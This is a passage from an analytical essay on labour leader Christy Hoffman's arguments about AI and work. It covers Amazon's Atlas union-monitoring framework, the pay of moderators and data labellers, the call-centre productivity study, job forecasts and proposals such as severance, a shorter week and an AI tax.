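Amazon denies that it uses Atlas to counter union activity, which is difficult to reconcile with a framework that lists "labour union targets". According to Novara Media, a spokesperson said that Atlas works only at the level of a site or building, that the company does not track individual employees' opinions or union membership, and that the tool shows where staff need more support. The denial about individuals is consistent with the scores, which rate warehouses rather than people. But Rosenblum quotes a passage about a "deep dive into the worker population driving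 the discussion", and the Staten Island entry refers to "internal activists". Amazon may well fix a broken fan or a shortage of breaks because of Atlas, which would help workers but also remove a reason to join a union.

Amazon says it respects freedom of association and collective bargaining, and its training documents tell managers not to threaten, interrogate or spy on workers. The British Columbia Labour Relations Board has not ruled on what the documents show. In May 2026 it barred Unifor from using them in its cases because the union's original complaints had not mentioned training, according to *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026).

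The documents are good evidence that Amazon monitors organising, but they do not show that the monitoring works. Delta was a tier 1 site, and its workers now have a union. Doorey explains in *The Odyssey* that the board certified the union without a vote because it found that Amazon had broken the law in several ways to defeat it, including by padding the list of employees. Amazon maintains that it has followed the law and is challenging the certification in court. Hoffman made her claim about organising in 2024, before the documents became public. Her November 2026 remarks about Amazon, as quoted by Gruenberg, concerned closed warehouses, union-busting and legal attacks on labour laws, which are probably bigger obstacles to a union than a risk score.

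### Content moderators and data labellers

Amazon's surveillance also depends on human reviewers whom warehouse workers never see. AI cameras follow workers as they put products on shelves, and a person reviews the video when the system fails. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) called these reviewers "a hidden workforce". Hoffman uses almost the same phrase for data supply chain workers in general. She told Context that they are mostly in the Global South and "being paid very little".

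She gave no figures, but Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, the subcontractor Sama, said workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax.

Hoffman also appeals to the public interest when she argues for content moderators. According to UNI Global Union, she said before the January 2025 Davos meeting that disinformation, violence and deepfakes would overrun social media without a "professional, well-trained, well-paid army of moderators", supported by ethical AI. Ten days earlier, Meta had announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its content rules. Better pay and training would probably help moderators apply a platform's rules well, but would not give them any say over the rules themselves, which were the main thing that changed at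 Meta.

UNI backs a project called African Tech Workers Rising, which helps these workers to organise. Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, presented the project's work at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to UNI Europa, the workers want higher wages and safer jobs, and they want large technology companies to answer for conditions at their subcontractors.

The last demand may be the most important, because a subcontractor has little to offer in negotiations if its client can take the work elsewhere. In 2023 Sama stopped moderating content for Facebook and laid off about 260 moderators in Nairobi, many of whom sued. Hoffman dealt with a similar problem in the Bangladesh Accord, which bound clothing brands to help make factories safe even though they did not own them. The brands signed it after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Moderators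 and data labellers would find it much harder to put similar pressure on clients, because their injuries are mostly psychological and out of public view.

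## Hoffman's answers to claims about productivity and jobs

Employers and forecasters usually defend AI at work by pointing to higher productivity and new jobs. Hoffman accepts that AI can raise productivity, but argues that workers get a share of the gain only if they have the power to claim it. Since 2023, she has become much less confident that employers intend to share it.

### How her tone changed

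In her November 2023 keynote, Hoffman described a study in which generative AI helped call-centre agents complete more work. "That's a good story," she said, according to UNI Global Union, because it could reduce turnover and make employment more stable. She left open whether the agents would earn more or only face more stress. In a January 2024 statement published by UNI Global Union (2024), she warned that AI would worsen inequality if its benefits were "hoarded by the few", but said stronger unions could address the risk "head on".

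A year later she said employers had moved from boosting workers with AI to replacing them. The UNI Global Union release gives no figures for this, but the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), published the same month, offers some support. In its survey of more than 1,000 companies, 41% planned to cut staff as AI automated tasks and 77% planned to train their workers, so some must have planned both. A single survey cannot show that employers had changed their plans since 2023.

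In July 2025 Hoffman told Brookings that talk of there being no jobs left in five or ten years was "hype", and that UNI was reassuring some workers that their jobs were not much at risk. She made an exception for customer service, where she had been hearing of staff cuts for about six months. By January 2026, Dludla reported, she was predicting that job losses that year would accelerate faster, and on a far greater scale, than governments were ready to manage.

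Alongside that forecast, Hoffman attacked "techno-authoritarianism". She said technology companies tell governments to deal with the social harms of AI while "capturing state power to shape policy in their own interests". Dludla's article gives no examples, so the charge is hard to assess. It matters to her case because most of her remedies need new laws or taxes and will fail if the companies can block them.

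Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more optimistic at the Davos meeting that month. He said that energy, chips and infrastructure were creating "jobs, jobs, jobs" and predicted higher pay for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers, according to Dawn. Other remarks at the meeting were closer to Hoffman's complaint that AI often means doing more with fewer workers. Rob Goldstein, BlackRock's chief operating officer, said the asset manager wanted to keep its headcount flat as it grew. The bank BNY said AI had cut the research needed to take on a new client from two days to 10 minutes.

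Amazon was also preparing more layoffs towards a goal of cutting about 30,000 corporate jobs, though the article does not show that AI was the reason. Two executives said companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they had planned anyway. Huang and Hoffman could both be right, because new jobs for electricians do little for bank clerks who have lost theirs.

### The call-centre study

Hoffman's "good story" came from a 2023 paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. *Generative AI at Work* describes a large software company whose support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. The company gave the assistant to 1,636 of the agents, mostly in autumn 2020 and the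 following winter.

Because the company could train only a few agents at a time, people on the same team started using the assistant on different dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in an agent's results with changes among coworkers who did not yet have it, while allowing for experience and busy seasons. Issues resolved per hour rose by 0.30 from an average of 1.97, or about 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

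Hoffman said in the keynote, and again in her January 2024 article, that the technology cut call times by 14%, but that figure is for the rise in issues resolved per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported it in the November 2023 version of their paper and revised it to 15% in the version published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, down 8.5% from 43 minutes. Much of the remaining gain came from agents handling more chats at the same time. The correct figures would have helped Hoffman, because handling more customers at once is directly relevant to her question about stress.

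According to UNI's summary of the keynote, Hoffman said customers were more satisfied, but in the article she wrote that workers were. The later version of the paper found no meaningful change in the customer satisfaction score. The evidence on workers is indirect but favourable. Customers were politer and asked for a manager less often, and fewer of the newer agents quit.

The study does not settle her question about pay because it has no data on individual pay. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay, and agents usually earned them by meeting targets for chats per hour and issues resolved. A faster agent might therefore earn more without any negotiation, unless the company raised the targets.

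A union could also bargain over payment for the data used to train AI. The company that made the assistant trained it on past chats and flagged those of top performers, who then gained least from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for such data, much as the Writers Guild wants to discuss payment when a studio licenses scripts for AI training.

The results may not apply to every call centre. *Generative AI in Action (2026)*, a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved interactions with customers but did not resolve more of their problems, and that it disrupted the best agents' work.

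Even where the 15% gain is real, an employer can use it in different ways. For example, 100 agents each working 40 hours a week would work 4,000 hours in total. If output per hour rose by 15%, they could do the same work in about 3,478 hours (4,000 ÷ 1.15), which is 13% fewer.

| Use of the gain (illustration) | Agents | Hours per week each | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 100 |
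| Fewer staff | 87 | 40 | 100 |
| Shorter week | 100 | about 35 | 100 |
| More output | 100 | 40 | 115 |

If the employer chooses more output, it can also raise pay, as long as there are enough customers. The productivity figure is the same in every case, so an agent cannot use it to predict whether they will get a shorter week or a redundancy notice. This is the strongest part of Hoffman's argument, and it holds whether the gain is 14% or 15%.

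### Trillions of dollars and millions of jobs

Hoffman made a similar point about the whole economy in the January 2024 article, writing that forecasts of AI "adding $7 trillion annually to the global economy" or raising corporate profits by $4.4 trillion were no triumph if AI also increased inequality and made jobs worse. She named no source, but the figures match two well-known forecasts from 2023.

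The first figure matches Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, which puts the increase at almost $7 trillion over a 10-year period. In the underlying report, Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that AI "could eventually increase annual global GDP by 7%". Yearly output would then be about $7 trillion higher than without AI. Hoffman's "annually" is correct in that sense, but a reader could easily take it to mean that output would grow by a further $7 trillion every year.

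The second figure, $4.4 trillion, is the top of a range. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that 63 uses of generative AI could create value equivalent to $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in corporate profits, according to Fast Company's *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*. McKinsey added that much of this value depends on affected employees moving to new kinds of work. The forecast therefore assumes the success of a transition that Hoffman expects to be difficult.

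She is more exact about jobs. She told Brookings that 22% of jobs would be disrupted by 2030, with new jobs equal to 14% of the total and 8% eliminated. These figures come from the World Economic Forum, which projects 170 million new jobs, equal to 14% of today's employment, and 92 million displaced, for a net gain of 78 million. Just before giving the percentages, she spoke of "8 million people, or how many million" losing out. The Forum's figure of 92 million is more than ten times as high, which strengthens her point.

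But besides AI, the forecast includes the effects of ageing populations, the green transition, trade tensions and the cost of living, and it relies partly on what employers expect to do. Hoffman told the Paris summit in February 2025 that AI was likely to displace "many millions" within five years even on modest projections, according to UNI Global Union. If she had the 92 million in mind, the forecast does not show how many of those losses AI would cause.

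A net gain in jobs also doesn't show that the people who lose jobs will get the new ones. The World Economic Forum expects the largest growth among farmworkers, delivery drivers and construction workers, and some of the fastest decline among cashiers and administrative assistants. A cashier may live in a different country from the new jobs, lack the skills for them or be unable to do heavy work, and the new jobs may pay less. New jobs can also go to young people entering the workforce. The World Economic Forum estimates that of every 100 workers, 59 will need new training by 2030 and 11 are unlikely to get it.

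This is why Hoffman wants a just transition for people whose jobs disappear. She admitted to Brookings that the idea has a poor record in climate policy, where coal miners in West Virginia and Australia have struggled to find other work.

### What has happened to jobs and pay so far

The most detailed recent data on American jobs come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed group of firms until June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

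Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap, which had been 15% in July 2025, came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

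Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller one. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. It is also largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

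Other studies find smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to Danish government records and found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand (2026)*. They also concluded that AI was not the main reason for the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. In the United States, an October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

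*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) draws on 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements from 41 countries. At foreign branches of companies that adopted AI, junior workers became a smaller share of the workforce, but mainly because the number of senior workers grew. Total employment may have grown slightly. A falling junior share therefore doesn't prove that junior jobs are disappearing.

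Hoffman's January 2026 forecast of rapidly accelerating job losses looks premature given this evidence, at least for the United States. The evidence fits better with what she told Context in October 2025, that fewer new graduates were getting some white-collar jobs in Britain and the United States and that the workers who remained felt squeezed. Some said their employers had them supervise AI coders instead of hiring new human ones. She called this anecdotal, but the American payroll data show a similar slowdown in hiring.

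The evidence on wages is less settled. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in those that used AI most. They found no effect on employment and concluded that firms were keeping the gains by holding down pay, with the lowest earners losing most. If they are right, the answer to Hoffman's 2023 question about pay is discouraging.

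There are reasons to doubt it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand (2026)* also links AI exposure to slower wage growth, but traces 3.86 of the 6.53 percentage points to a pattern that already existed between 2015 and 2019. The ADP data show little change in base pay, but base pay excludes bonuses, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. A call-centre agent would probably notice a change in bonuses first.

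### Sharing the gains and the costs

Hoffman's remedies go beyond bargaining, partly because few of the affected workers have a union. She told Brookings that European employers are less likely to dismiss people because they have to give notice and usually have to consult and pay severance, and she would like American employers to face similar requirements. Severance pay would give workers income while they look for another job and make employers think harder about replacing them.

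The usual objection is that employers who expect to pay for dismissals will hire more cautiously. Costly dismissal tends to reduce both firing and hiring, so its effect on total employment is uncertain. The objection is especially strong here because the clearest warning sign in the American data is weak hiring of young people. Severance does not help graduates who never get a job, and it may make a firm that is unsure what AI will do next year even less willing to hire them.

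The effect of severance on hiring depends largely on its design. If it were two weeks' pay for each year of service, for example, dismissing someone after 15 years would cost 30 weeks' pay, but dismissing a recruit after one year would cost only two, so the rule would probably do little harm to entry-level hiring. Hoffman has not suggested an amount or said how long someone would have to work to qualify.

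She also proposes tax incentives for employers that keep staff and train them for other roles. This avoids the hiring problem but could waste public money. Almost half of the employers in the World Economic Forum's survey expected to move staff out of roles exposed to AI, so a tax break would pay many of them for something they already planned to do. To avoid this, the government would need a way to identify jobs that were really at risk, and Hoffman does not offer one.

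Her scepticism about retraining is well founded. She told Context that workers have no confidence in "the retraining obsession" and that training should lead to "other actual jobs". The ADP study offers some indirect support for her preference for on-the-job training. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. A classroom course may therefore teach the kind of knowledge that AI supplies most readily. But training at the same employer requires a vacancy there, and a company that wants to keep its headcount flat may have few.

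A shorter working week is the most direct way to share a productivity gain without cutting jobs. Hoffman says only that it "has to be on the table", and does not say whether weekly pay would stay the same. In the call-centre illustration, a 35-hour week at full pay would give workers almost all of the gain and leave the employer to pay for the software. A 37.5-hour week would split the gain between them, since output would still rise by about 8%. The gain in the study was also uneven. The most skilled agents did not resolve more issues per hour, so they would get less done in a shorter week or have to rush.

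Her proposal for a tax on AI is the least developed. Hoffman has not said what the tax would apply to, how high it would be or how governments would spend the money. She told Context that companies that develop or deploy AI should pay taxes "commensurate with the impact their products will have", and in January 2026 she called for "new tax structures". The idea has support outside the unions. At Davos, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates mentioned taxing AI activities as one way to help workers.

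If "impact" means lost jobs, tax officials would have to decide which losses AI had caused, which economists with millions of payroll records cannot yet do. A tax on all use of AI would be easier to collect, but it would also fall on the tools that help workers, which Hoffman wants tax policy to favour. The revenue could also go to a different country from the one where jobs were lost. In the call-centre study, 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, so if a company like that replaced its agents, a tax paid in America would not reach most of them unless governments agreed to share it.
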